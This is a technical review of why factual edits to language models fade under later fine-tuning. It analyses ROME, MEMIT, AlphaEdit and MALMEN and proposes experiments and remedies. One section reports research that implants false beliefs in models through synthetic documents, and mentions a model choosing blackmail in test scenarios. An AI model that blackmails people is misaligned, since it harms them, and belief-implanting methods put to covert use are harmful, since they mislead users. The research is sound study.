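Gradual drift can look like a sudden loss of the edit. The matrix and the key change by the same amount at every stage, but a test that only checks which object scores higher shows no failure until just before stage 3.

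The shifted key alone causes much of this damage. At stage 3, it would reduce the target's score from 2 to 0.8 even if W' had not changed. If the key had moved to (0.4, −0.8) instead, it would return (0, 0), and the edit would be lost entirely.

Even a small shift in a key can greatly weaken a ROME edit, because the edit changes the output for a key k in proportion to (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk, where k∗ is the original key. If the matrix stores the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), and k∗ is (1, 0), then C⁻¹k∗ is (1, −1). Shifting the key by (0, 0.3) removes 30% of the edit's effect, even though the shift is at right angles to k∗. If C were the identity, the same shift would remove none of it. C⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions that are rare in the Wikipedia sample, so an edit could be particularly sensitive to drift in those directions, but it is unknown whether fine-tuning moves keys that way.

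This illustration uses invented numbers and is not a finding. It leaves out the layers above the edit, which can change how a value turns into a word, and it includes only two objects, so a third answer such as "Intel" is impossible. It also takes D and δ as given, so it doesn't explain why training on unrelated text produces changes that hurt the edit.

### Larger changes in a different direction

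Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations, the vectors that represent tokens at each layer. They ran all four versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 on 80 prompts, 40 about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks, and measured how far each version's activations were from the original model's.

Fine-tuning moved the activations much further than editing did, and at every layer, whereas editing mainly changed them from the edited layers onwards. Cheng and colleagues compared the directions of the two shifts by cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal), and describe them as nearly orthogonal. They conclude that an edit makes a small, local change, which the broad drift from fine-tuning can overwrite.

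The measurements don't establish this, because a shift at right angles to the edit doesn't cancel any of it. Suppose editing moves an activation by a distance of 1 and fine-tuning moves it by 3 at right angles. The combined shift has length √10 (about 3.16), and its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the fine-tuning shift but only 0.32 with the editing shift. A model that was edited and then fine-tuned therefore looks much more like one that was only fine-tuned than one that was only edited, even though the edit's full contribution is still there.

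Chance would also produce near-orthogonality. An activation in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large have a cosine similarity between about −0.05 and 0.05 in 95% of cases. If fine-tuning worked directly against edits, the similarity should be clearly negative.

A large orthogonal shift could still weaken an edit indirectly. Transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the next module uses it, so a big addition in one direction shrinks the rest. But the vector also includes the original activation. If that activation has a length of 10, and the activation, edit and fine-tuning shift are all at right angles to one another, adding the shift shrinks the edit's share by only about 4%. Fine-tuning might instead raise the scores of rival answers without cancelling the edit. The length of a shift isn't enough to detect this, because it doesn't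 depend on which words the shift favours.

The choice of prompts also makes the effect of editing look smaller. Half of the prompts are unrelated to the edited facts, and editing methods are designed to leave the model's behavior on such prompts unchanged. If an edit moved activations by 4 on the related prompts and by 0 on the others, the reported average would be 2.

Cheng and colleagues plotted the models' activations with UMAP, which compresses long vectors into a few dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. Across all 80 prompts, the two fine-tuned versions overlap and are clearly separate from the edited version, which overlaps with the original. But when they plotted GPT-J on only the prompts about edited facts, the activations of all four versions were mixed together. The clear separation appeared on prompts from the fine-tuning tasks, where one would expect training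 to have the largest effect. The researchers also chose the UMAP settings that separated the clusters most, so the size of the gaps means little.

#### Edits that lasted and edits that were lost

It is more useful to compare edits that survived fine-tuning with edits that didn't. Cheng and colleagues drew 20 prompts at random from each group. In all three models, the surviving edits had moved activations further before fine-tuning. This fits the two-by-two example, where it takes more drift to erase a larger lead. If the edit had installed (0, 4) instead of (0, 2), the same three stages of training would have left an output of (0.36, 1.12), with the target's value still the larger of the two.

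The link between smaller shifts and erasure is only a correlation from a small sample. Some facts may be both easier to edit and easier to keep, for example because the model already gave the target a fairly high probability. The groups may also be flawed, because in this analysis the paper counts an edit as erased if the fine-tuned model answers wrongly, without stating that the edit must have worked before fine-tuning. If the erased group included edits that had failed from the start, its smaller shifts would be expected.

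The same comparison for direction cannot be used as published because the text contradicts the plot's caption. The text says that erased edits resemble the fine-tuning shift slightly more than stable edits do, citing the higher curves in the plot's top row, but the caption says that row shows the stable edits.

### Directions that the training data leaves free

Cheng and colleagues have a separate explanation for the lost edits they found with AlphaEdit, which writes into the null space of the preserved keys. They argue that directions in this space don't affect the model's outputs and therefore don't affect the training loss. Fine-tuning can then put new or conflicting information there without penalty.

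But the absence of a penalty does not by itself change the weights. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an error signal and the token's key, so if every training key is orthogonal to a direction, plain gradient descent does not change the matrix's output for that direction. In the two-by-two example, if the edited key is (1, 0) and every training key is a multiple of (0, 1), training changes only the second column of the matrix, and the output for (1, 0) stays the same. By this argument, AlphaEdit's edits should be unusually safe from changes to the matrix that stores them.

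Common training methods don't follow the gradient exactly, though, so they could still damage an edit whose key is at right angles to the training key. AdamW divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's recent typical size. For a training key of (3, 1), this can produce an update that acts like one for the key (1, 1), which changes the output for (1, −3), a key at right angles to (3, 1).

LoRA could spread changes further. It normally starts with random numbers in the matrix A and zeros in B, so training changes B first. If A is the single row (0.6, 0.8), any change to B that alters the output for (0, 1) also alters the output for (1, 0) by 0.6/0.8, or three quarters, as much, although the two keys are at right angles. With a random A of rank 8, the typical spillover between two orthogonal keys of equal length would be about 1/√8, or 35%, in a random direction. Some of it would cancel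 out over many training examples.

If this is right, adapters with a higher rank should damage edits less. He et al. found that more edits to image models survived DoRA as its rank increased, which fits, but they used different models and editing methods.

GPT-J lost more edits under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, which is also consistent with spillover from adapters. But this happened with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so it isn't a weakness specific to AlphaEdit's null-space projection. GPT-J also learned much more about the training tasks with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

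Later training may use the null space where AlphaEdit stores its changes. AlphaEdit estimates this space from Wikipedia facts, but a model can use other directions when it processes other text. Kwon, Kim and colleagues argue that editors which rely on a covariance matrix protect only the directions found in their reference text, and that neither Wikipedia nor the original pretraining data covers the directions a model uses after instruction tuning and similar training. Their evidence concerns the loss of mathematical and programming ability after editing, not the loss of edits. If they are right, however, training on commonsense questions or instructions could produce gradients in the directions where AlphaEdit stores its changes, which would put the edits at risk.

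The argument also fails for prompts about the edited subject. The key for "Windows Mobile 6.5" must have a component in the null space, since AlphaEdit's change would otherwise have no effect on it. The supposedly unused directions therefore largely determine the answer on these prompts. Training on a text about a Windows Mobile phone would send a gradient through the edited value, which might strengthen or weaken the edit depending on the text's content.

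If the training data never mentions the subject, the loss doesn't constrain the edited answer, whether the edit was made with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME. The same is true of any unedited fact that the data doesn't mention. So to support the explanation for AlphaEdit in particular, someone would have to split Dk∗ into the contributions from the key's null-space component and from the rest of the key, then show that the first causes most of the damage.

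### One phrasing and one answer

Wen and Zhang suggest that edits are fragile because of how the model acquires them. During pretraining, a fact appears in many different sentences. An edit usually changes a few layers to enforce one phrasing of the fact, and raises the probability of the target answer to nearly 100%. The answers to unedited facts had an average probability of only 41% according to the paper's appendix, or about 60% according to its main text.

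Earlier work supports the first half of this account, that edits often fit one input too closely. De Cao, Aziz and Titov tested fine-tuning as an editing method in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021). In their fact-checking task, training a single layer gave the best balance between making the edit and keeping other answers unchanged, but the model often didn't change its answer to paraphrases of the same statement. On question answering, fine-tuning generalised better but damaged what the model already knew.

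*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* describes a related problem in newer methods. Edited models give the edit target too much probability even on harder questions where it isn't the answer, such as questions that combine the edited fact with another. The paper's explanation is that editing trains a direct link from the prompt to the target. An edit can therefore be both too narrow, failing on a paraphrase, and too broad, producing "Apple" whenever the prompt resembles the edited one.

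These studies test models right after editing, so they don't show that overfitted edits are easier to lose. A near-certain answer should, if anything, last longer, because its lead over the alternatives is larger. The surviving edits in Cheng and colleagues' comparison also had the larger initial shifts, so high confidence alone can't explain why edits are lost. A more plausible argument is that an edit made from one phrasing works only over a narrow range of keys. If training shifts the key, that edit may be lost, while one that works over a wider range should survive.

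Some published results fit this version. MALMEN's edits lasted best in Llama 3 8B, and MALMEN builds on MEND, which trains its editor networks on rephrased questions. However, the depth of MALMEN's edits could also explain the result. ROME's edits survived well after training on factual statements, which also fits if training on that format preserved the necessary conditions.

Paraphrase scores provide weaker support for this explanation. In one CounterFact run with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered success on the original prompts from 100% to 90.55%, and on paraphrases from 95.75% to 77.03%. (The table gives the model as Llama 2, but it may be GPT-2 XL.) The drop on paraphrases was about twice as large, which would make sense if they relied on a weaker effect of the edit. However, in a run with 100 edits from the same table, both scores rose after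 training. If the explanation is right, the edits that worked on paraphrases should also be the ones that survived on their original prompts, but neither run shows whether they were.

### Elasticity

The fourth explanation comes from research on alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and safe. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) define elasticity as an aligned model's tendency to revert to the distribution of behaviour it learned in pretraining when it is fine-tuned further. An October 2025 revision of the paper by Wen and Zhang uses this idea to explain why edited facts are less durable than pretrained ones.

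In their formal argument, Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a data compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and k = |D₁|/|D₂|. They derive that training on a small amount of new data changes the model's compression of D₂ faster than its compression of D₁, by a factor of order k. If D₁ is 1,000 times as large as D₂, the model should lose its fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

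For an edit, D₂ would be a single statement against millions of documents, so k would be enormous and the edit should disappear almost at once. Apple's rapid fall in the first 94 training steps seems to fit this prediction. The later levelling-off also seems to fit, because Ji and colleagues found that models revert quickly at first and then change more slowly. But the lead in the two-by-two example also shrinks by less at each stage (0.96, 0.68 and 0.40), and that example contains no pretraining data, so the shape of the curve is poor evidence for elasticity.

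The theorem may not apply to edits, because it concerns models that learn from datasets of different sizes. ROME calculates a weight change that produces a chosen value, and the number of sentences behind the edit doesn't directly affect the edit's strength. In Llama 3 8B, MALMEN's retention rate was more than twice ROME's. If the ratio of dataset sizes determined whether edits survive, edits of the same facts by ROME, one-layer fine-tuning and MALMEN should be about equally fragile.

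Ji and colleagues also report stronger elasticity in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Neither of the two main studies of lost edits found a corresponding pattern, but the models they compared differ in too many other ways for the results to refute the prediction.

When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model seldom returns to its original answer. This is the most serious objection to the idea that fine-tuning pulls the model back to its pretraining distribution, which should have made "Microsoft" the most likely answer for Windows Mobile 6.5 again. After fine-tuning, the most likely answer was "Intel", which had not been among the top three before the edit. The average over 50 ROME edits showed the same pattern.

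There are two ways to defend elasticity against this. One is that Wen and Zhang's filter may have suppressed the true answers, but most unedited facts survived training on the same filtered text. The other is that the model returns to a general pattern, such as naming a technology company, and not to a particular fact. This fits "Intel" well, but it gives up the prediction that distinguished elasticity from other explanations, since any explanation in which the edit weakens also predicts a word of the right kind.

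A more modest idea is that well-established facts are harder to change. *Diagnosing Model Editing via Knowledge Spectrum* (2025) sorts facts by popularity, by whether the model already knew them and by question type. It reports that adding an unknown fact is consistently easier, and does less damage, than overwriting a known one. This finding is about editing itself, but if old knowledge also displaces edits during fine-tuning, added facts should last longer than replaced ones. Wen and Zhang's data can't test this because they edited only facts the model already knew. Cheng and colleagues' data don't allow the comparison either, because the success tests for zsRE and CounterFact differ.

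### Observations that would separate the causes

Swapping weights between saved copies would show where the damage happens. If a model has lost an edit after full fine-tuning, an experimenter can put W' back into the edited layer and keep all the other fine-tuned weights. If the target returns, the change D was necessary for the edit to be lost. If it doesn't, restoring the lower layers instead would test the shifted key, and restoring the upper layers would test whether the model now turns the same value into a different word. At stage 3 of the two-by-two example, restoring the matrix gives (0, 0.8), so the target scores higher again, while restoring the key gives (0.9, 0.8), so the old object still scores higher.

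The swap shows only where an edit fails, so the experiment should also vary how the edits are made to find out why. The same facts could be edited using one phrasing or ten, with both versions stopped at the same starting probability. If the ten-phrasing edits last longer, the narrowness of an edit affects its survival independently of the model's confidence in it. Varying the starting probability while keeping the phrasing fixed would test whether larger initial shifts protect an edit or are only correlated with its survival.

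The decisive test of elasticity is to compare the probability of the old answer during training on unfiltered text with that of equally common words of the same kind. Elasticity predicts that "Microsoft" will regain its original lead over "Intel" as the edited answer, "Apple", becomes less likely. If "Intel" becomes more likely just as readily, the edit has weakened, but the model has no particular tendency to return to its original answer.

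## Edited facts compared with facts learned in pretraining

Wen and Zhang tested whether edits are lost only through ordinary forgetting, which would damage everything a model knows to the same degree. They compared edited facts with 100 unedited control facts, and in most of their runs the models retained a smaller share of the edited facts. The table gives retention rates for Llama 3 8B after instruction tuning.

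| Editing method | Edited facts | Pretrained facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.374 | 0.824 | 0.450 |
| One-layer fine-tuning | 0.634 | 0.831 | 0.197 |
| MALMEN | 0.815 | 0.817 | 0.002 |

The gap for ROME is nearly six times its standard error of about 8 points, so chance can't explain it. The gap for one-layer fine-tuning is about two and a half times its standard error. In GPT-2 XL, the control facts stayed near 80% through all four kinds of training, whichever method had edited the model, while retention of the edited facts varied widely.

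### A drop before fine-tuning began

In MALMEN's row, edited and pretrained facts have similar final rates, but only the edited facts declined much during fine-tuning. Every edited fact worked when fine-tuning began, and the rate then fell from 1.0 to 0.815. The pretrained control facts started at 1.0 in the original model, had already fallen to about 0.8 right after editing, and lost almost nothing more during fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang point this out and warn that similar final rates don't make edited facts equivalent to pretrained ones.

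The early drop is strange because it means that changing one fact made the model lose about 20 of 100 unrelated ones. When Meng and colleagues made single ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, success on prompts about neighbouring subjects fell by less than 3 points, even though those prompts are much closer to the edit than the control facts are. Their test is more lenient, since it compares only two answers, but other results also suggest a measurement problem. The drop was about the same for every editing method, although one-layer fine-tuning disturbs other answers far more than ROME does. Wen and Zhang also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL without editing it first, and it retained a similar share of the control facts to the edited models. Fine-tuning must therefore have caused the whole drop in the unedited model, even though it caused almost none of the drop in the edited ones.

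Both patterns would make sense if the original model also got about 80% under the scoring procedure. Its 100% figure could come from how the researchers selected the facts rather than from the same scoring procedure. A small difference between the two procedures, such as in numerical precision or prompt spacing, could change the top answer when it is only slightly more probable than the next, but would be unlikely to displace an edit target that has 99% probability. Running the scoring code on the original model would show whether this explanation is right.

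The result would matter most for MALMEN. If the original GPT-2 XL really scores 100%, fine-tuning alone lowers its score by about 20 points, roughly as much as MALMEN's edits lose on three of the four tasks, so those edits would be about as durable as pretrained facts. If it scores 80%, fine-tuning removes almost no pretrained facts, and MALMEN's edits are clearly less durable. In Llama 3 8B, edits made with ROME or one-layer fine-tuning lose more than 20 points in either case.

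The average could also stay the same while the set of facts the model recalls changes. Fine-tuning might remove ten control facts and restore ten others that the edit had suppressed, and the rate would stay at 80%. Detecting this would require a record of results for each fact.

### Why near-certain answers fail first

Edit targets start with a probability above 99%, compared with roughly 40% to 60% for the true answers to the control facts, yet the edits fail first.

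In the control facts for GPT-2 XL, the true answer has an average probability of 0.409 and the runner-up 0.092. The natural logarithm of their ratio, 1.5, is a rough measure of the true answer's lead, which is how much change it can absorb before the runner-up overtakes it. In the Windows Mobile case, Apple's lead right after the edit is ln(0.992/0.004), or 5.5. After 188 steps of training on web text, Apple was behind Intel by 0.4, a change of almost 6. A change of 1.5 would have made a typical control fact fail, but most control facts survived. If the Windows Mobile edit is typical, the same kind of training must have shifted the scores for edited facts about four times as much as those for pretrained facts. An answer's starting probability doesn't determine how much training shifts its score.

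Gu and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a highly probable fact is secure. They edited Llama 3 8B Instruct with RLEdit, an editor that uses a trained network as MEND does. The new answer's log probability was on average 8.17 higher than the old one's, a difference that makes the new answer about 3,500 times as likely. The edited model still often failed to choose the new answer in multiple-choice questions.

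Pretrained facts appear in many phrasings during pretraining, and Wen and Zhang suggest they also last because the model stores them across more layers than an edit changes. Their evidence is an experiment that trained only five neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. Edited facts were retained worst when the trained layers were centred on the edited one, while control facts were retained about equally well whichever layers were trained.

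Spreading a fact over layers would help if training disturbed each layer independently. Suppose training changes each layer's contribution to a fact's lead by a random amount, with a standard deviation as large as the contribution itself. A fact that depends on one layer then loses its lead about 16% of the time. If ten layers contribute equally, the changes mostly cancel, and the fact loses its lead less than 0.1% of the time. But if training weakens all ten contributions together, spreading the fact does not help.

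The layer experiment doesn't confirm that pretrained facts have this advantage. Training all the layers barely lowered retention of the control facts, so training only five could hardly show where those facts are vulnerable. MEMIT's edits span six layers but lasted less well than ROME's, though writing ten facts at once may have reduced retention more than spreading the edits across layers improved it.

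### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

The edited facts are all false and the control facts are all true, so the two groups differ in more than how the model acquired them. After the edit, GPT-2 XL presumably still associates Windows with Microsoft in many other contexts, and nothing else it learned connects Windows Mobile to Apple. Related knowledge usually supports a true fact and might protect it during training.

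The selection also favours the control group. Wen and Zhang kept only facts for which the true answer led by at least 0.1, which left 1,434 candidates from CounterFact's training split for GPT-2 XL and 4,939 for Llama 3 8B. They chose both groups this way, so the edits were among the hardest, since each had to overturn an answer the model was confident about, and the control facts were among those the model knew best.

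Frequency is another difference. The model may have read a control fact hundreds of times in pretraining, and it had probably never read the edited version. The experiment doesn't match the facts on this, and can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of editing. Three further control groups would help:

| Facts to compare with the false edits | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
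| True facts the model didn't know, added by the same editing method | Whether being false makes an edit less durable |
| Pretrained facts that were rare in the training data | Whether the control facts last because they are frequent |
| New facts added by ordinary continued training | Whether all recently added facts are fragile |

zsRE edits have true targets, but the published averages mix new facts with ones the unedited model already knew. For rare facts, one would need a model with public training data, such as OLMo, to count how often each fact occurred.

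### New facts fade during pretraining too

The closest existing substitute for the third control group comes from Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights from saved intermediate copies. They inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the normal training text. Each passage appeared once, ten times in identical wording, or ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between repetitions. Pretraining then continued without the passages.

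Each time the model trained on a passage, the log probability of the facts in it jumped and then sank again. Chang and colleagues measured the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ₀) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ is the log probability of the tested phrase, and ℓ₀ is its value before the model saw the passage. R falls steadily with the logarithm of time:

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂/t₁)

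A larger constant a means faster forgetting. If the logarithm is base 10, which the paper doesn't specify, a value of 0.25 means each tenfold increase in training steps removes another quarter of the original gain. Most of the loss therefore comes early, as it did for ROME edits.

Varied phrasing slowed the forgetting slightly. On sentences taken from the passages, the constant for the 7-billion-weight model was between 0.20 and 0.26 with identical wording and between 0.18 and 0.21 with paraphrases. Across three pretraining stages and three kinds of test question, paraphrased facts faded more slowly in seven of nine comparisons, equally fast in one and faster in one. The constant fell by at most a quarter. This supports the idea that many phrasings make a fact more durable, but an effect of this size would be far too small to explain the gap between ROME's edits and pretrained facts. However,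 ten paraphrases may poorly represent the hundreds of ways people mention a well-known fact.

Scoring edits in the same way would allow a direct comparison with facts learned in pretraining. Only one figure needed to score the Windows Mobile edit is missing, the probability of "Apple" before the edit. If it was 1%, the edit kept 74% of its gain after 94 steps and 35% after 281. It lost 39 percentage points between those steps, whereas a constant of 0.25 predicts a loss of 12. The edit would then be much less durable than a fact added by ordinary training, but a single case can't establish this because the models, learning rates and batch sizes differ too much.

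Batch size is a particular problem when comparing edited facts with facts learned in pretraining. When Chang and colleagues cut the number of texts per training step from 2,048 to 128, the model completely forgot a fact after dozens of times fewer tokens. Part of the difference arises because the smaller batch takes 16 times as many steps to cover the same amount of text. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, and Wen and Zhang used 64 or 256 texts per step.

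Chang and colleagues also infer that a model never learns a fact if the gaps between its appearances are too long, because each gain fades before the next appearance. The control group of pretrained facts therefore excludes fragile ones, since any fact the model knows at the end of pretraining has already survived long stretches of unrelated text. Edits have not been filtered in this way when fine-tuning begins.

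### Lost facts and lost task behaviour

A model can stop answering a question correctly while it still holds the fact. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthday and university, and then on questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

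Zheng and colleagues then took saved copies of the model, retrained them for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end of training. The retraining contained nothing about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts throughout. It had lost only its ability to use them to answer this kind of question, and Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

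The same test could work for edits. A researcher could make 1,000 edits with MEMIT, fine-tune the model until many of them fail, retrain it on 500 of the edited statements, and test the other 500. If the model recalled those again, the edits had survived in the weights. However, the retraining could also teach the model to give false but plausible answers, some of which would match an edit target by luck. To measure how often that happens, the researcher would need to retrain an unedited copy of the model in the same way.

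Spurious forgetting probably can't explain the gap between edited and pretrained facts, though. Wen and Zhang test both groups with the same kind of sentence, so if fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to complete such sentences, the control facts would have failed too. The answers that usually replace the edited ones also suggest that this ability is intact. "Intel", for example, is a sensible kind of answer to a question about who developed a product. Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since LoRA training barely changed the zsRE score of unedited GPT-J.

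A narrower version could still be true. Fine-tuning might shift the subjects' keys in a way that disrupts a ROME edit but not pretrained facts. Retraining on other edits might then correct the keys and restore the lost answers.

### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning adds a fact in a way closer to pretraining. A language model writes thousands of articles, reports and textbook pages that treat the new fact as true, and the target model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Each claim took 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts.

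These facts were much more robust than AlphaEdit's edits. Models trained on the documents used the false claim in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and their responses usually defended it even when another model generated counterarguments. AlphaEdit often installed one aspect of a claim without the rest. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, because Slocum and colleagues had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits, and the method works best with short subjects and objects.

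Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More varied documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but they greatly increased how often it used the documents' claim in indirectly related contexts. A fact can therefore get the same score on direct questions whether or not the model has connected it to its other knowledge.

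Their results also suggest that the truth of a fact can seriously confound comparisons between edits and pretrained facts. The more plausible a false claim was to the original model, the more firmly the documents implanted it. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts by the same procedure, then trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to tell true from false. The classifiers could still identify most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. This may not mean that the model disbelieved the facts they identified, since the documents for implausible claims could differ in other ways. The tests of lost edits did not implant true facts alongside false ones.

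In this work, a belief is "robust" if it withstands arguments and instructions in the prompt. The weights stay fixed during these tests, so the results don't show whether the belief withstands further training.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, come closer to testing that. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on documents that mention invented entities, and then on 200,000 examples of instruction following, science and programming. Afterwards the model put the probability that these entities were real at about 95%, against 53% for a copy not trained on the documents. Its belief in other invented entities was only 5 points higher than the copy's, so it hadn't simply started to accept everything. This is good evidence that a belief learned from documents can last through a lot of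 later training. However, Nutter and colleagues report no score from just before the instruction training, so the result isn't a retention rate, and believing that a company exists is weaker than knowing who developed its product.

They also tested five false claims by adding weight changes together. They trained the base model on documents about each claim, then added the resulting change to the finished, instruction-trained model:

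W_final = W_base + Δ_documents + Δ_post-training

The model's average belief in the claims was 82%, compared with 10% without the documents and 93% after training the finished model on the documents directly. The weight changes from a full commercial round of instruction training therefore don't cancel a belief of this kind. Training the model after it has learned the claims could still weaken the belief more, because each step would depend on weights that already contain the claims.

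Values implanted with documents seem to be less durable. Nutter and colleagues examined a model with 120 billion weights that other researchers had trained on documents about good conduct. Before instruction training, it chose blackmail in 0% of test scenarios, compared with 19% for a model trained without the documents. After the first stage of instruction training, the rates were 31.5% and 37%, so the gap had shrunk from 19 percentage points to 5.5. The two results come from different models and measure different things, but they are a reason not to assume that everything a model learns from documents lasts.

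Neither experiment includes a weight edit. A direct comparison would implant the same false claims in two copies of a model, one by training it on documents and the other with AlphaEdit, and match the copies on how often they give the new answer. Both copies would then get the same fine-tuning. If the claims learned from documents lasted much longer, the fragility of edits would come from how editing methods write facts, and not just from the facts being new or false.

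## Ways to make edits last

If edits are fragile because of how editing methods write them, a better method should help. Other remedies protect the edit during fine-tuning or reapply it afterwards. The table lists the main remedies and the experiments that tested them.

| Remedy | When it acts | Test of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Several phrasings per fact | At the edit | Later fine-tuning |
| Mini-batch fine-tuning (LocFT-BF) | At the edit | Many edits, no later fine-tuning |
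| Rescaled edits (Norm-Anchor Scaling) | At the edit | Further edits only |
| Frozen layers | During fine-tuning | Later fine-tuning, with conflicting results |
| Penalty on activation changes | During fine-tuning | None, a proposal |
| Projected training updates | During fine-tuning | None, a proposal |
| Rehearsal of edited facts | During fine-tuning | None in the two main studies |
| Editing again | After fine-tuning | None in the two main studies |

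Results conflict on whether freezing layers preserves edits. Wen and Zhang preserved edits by training only the last eight layers of GPT-2 XL, but Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer.

### Several phrasings of one fact

In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Wen and Zhang report that edits made with enough added paraphrases last at least as well as pretrained facts. This is the most encouraging result for any remedy, but matching pretrained facts still allows substantial loss. In Llama 3 8B, MALMEN's edits already lasted as well as pretrained facts without added paraphrases, and almost one in five of them was still lost.

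The two-by-two example shows how paraphrases could help. The edited matrix W' returned (0, 2) for the key (1, 0), but only (0, 1) once the key had drifted to (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the edit instead uses three phrasings, with the keys (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and the target for each is (0, 2). No matrix can match all three exactly. The best least-squares fit has the rows (0, 0) and (2.28, 0), and it returns (0, 1.82) for the drifted key, so the same drift now has little effect. However, the key (0, 1), whose output the original edit did not change, now returns (0, 0). An edit that covers more keys is more likely to change other facts, unless the method also trains on examples of what should stay the same.

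With ROME and MEMIT, many paraphrases would add no new key. These methods take the key from the subject's last token, which only receives information from earlier text. "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" and "Windows Mobile 6.5 is a product of" therefore have the same key. "The developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 is" has a different key because it has extra words before the subject. A test of paraphrases with these methods should vary the text before the subject as well as the text after it.

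Several phrasings may help because they make the edit work over a wider range of keys. This is a simpler explanation than elasticity, which Wen and Zhang propose, since fifteen sentences instead of one would still be a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining.

The benefit of paraphrasing may also be smaller, since it slowed forgetting by at most a quarter in Chang and colleagues' pretraining experiments. If paraphrases help edits much more than that, part of the gain could come from the additional training rather than the varied wording. A control group of facts edited with fifteen copies of a single sentence would separate the two effects.

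In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) edited 1,266 recently changed facts from Wikidata. For each fact, they trained on the fact itself, 15 generated paraphrases and 10 prompts about other facts. This was competitive with MEMIT, while fine-tuning on the facts alone worked badly. The comparison measures how well the edits work right after editing, so it doesn't show that they last.

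### Fine-tuning on all the edits together

Yang (2026) argues in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that fine-tuning has a poor reputation as an editing method because of how researchers ran it. They usually trained the model on one fact until it was fully learned before moving on to the next, which Yang calls depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning it makes several passes through the whole dataset in small batches.

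A small example shows why the order of training matters. One row of a weight matrix starts at (0, 0) and has to give 1 for the key (1, 0) and −1 for the key (0.6, 0.8). Training on the first fact alone moves the row to (1, 0). Training on the second alone then moves it to (0.04, −1.28), which is correct for the second key but gives 0.04 instead of 1 for the first. If training alternates between the two facts, the row approaches (1, −2), which is correct for both.

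Yang tested layers and components in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found that training almost any of these layers or components could add new facts. Training the MLPs in the middle to late layers best preserved the models' other abilities. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains only those MLPs and uses the breadth-first order. On 3,000 facts from each of three datasets, it had a higher success rate than MEMIT, AlphaEdit and four other methods in every setting. It also worked with 100,000 edits and on a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights.

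Yang reports no tests of further training on the edited model, and the way the method works gives little reason to expect the edits to survive it. Breadth-first training protects each edit from the others by repeatedly returning to all of them. Downstream fine-tuning no longer includes any of them, so for the edits it is like the second fact in the example. However, LocFT-BF may benefit from writing to later layers than ROME does, since MALMEN's edits in the last layers of Llama 3 8B lasted best in Wen and Zhang's comparison. Yang also used that model, so it would be easy to test this by repeating Wen and Zhang's instruction tuning on a copy edited with LocFT-BF.

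### Why surviving more edits isn't enough

Much recent work tries to make edits last through thousands of further edits. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why locate-then-edit methods often collapse in such a sequence. For a ROME-style edit with C equal to the identity, the squared size of the matrix (the sum of its squared entries) changes by

‖W'‖² − ‖W‖² = (‖v∗‖² − ‖Wk∗‖²) / ‖k∗‖²

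In the two-by-two example, the edit replaces the old value (1, 0), whose squared length is 1, with (0, 2), whose squared length is 4. The squared size of the matrix therefore grows by 3, from 2 to 5. In a real model, a larger matrix makes the next edit's value longer, which enlarges the matrix again, and the growth becomes roughly exponential.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, rescales each new value vector to a fixed length before writing it. They set that length using trial edits on the original model. After they made 19,086 zsRE edits to GPT-J one at a time with this rescaling, efficacy was 92.08%.

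Their results for two older methods can be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues, who used the same model and dataset but fine-tuned the model after 10,000 edits. The numbers are efficacy in percent.

| Method | After 19,086 single edits | After 10,000 edits | After 10,000 edits and LoRA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 2.01 | 96.63 | 66.52 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.13 | 89.81 | 49.97 |

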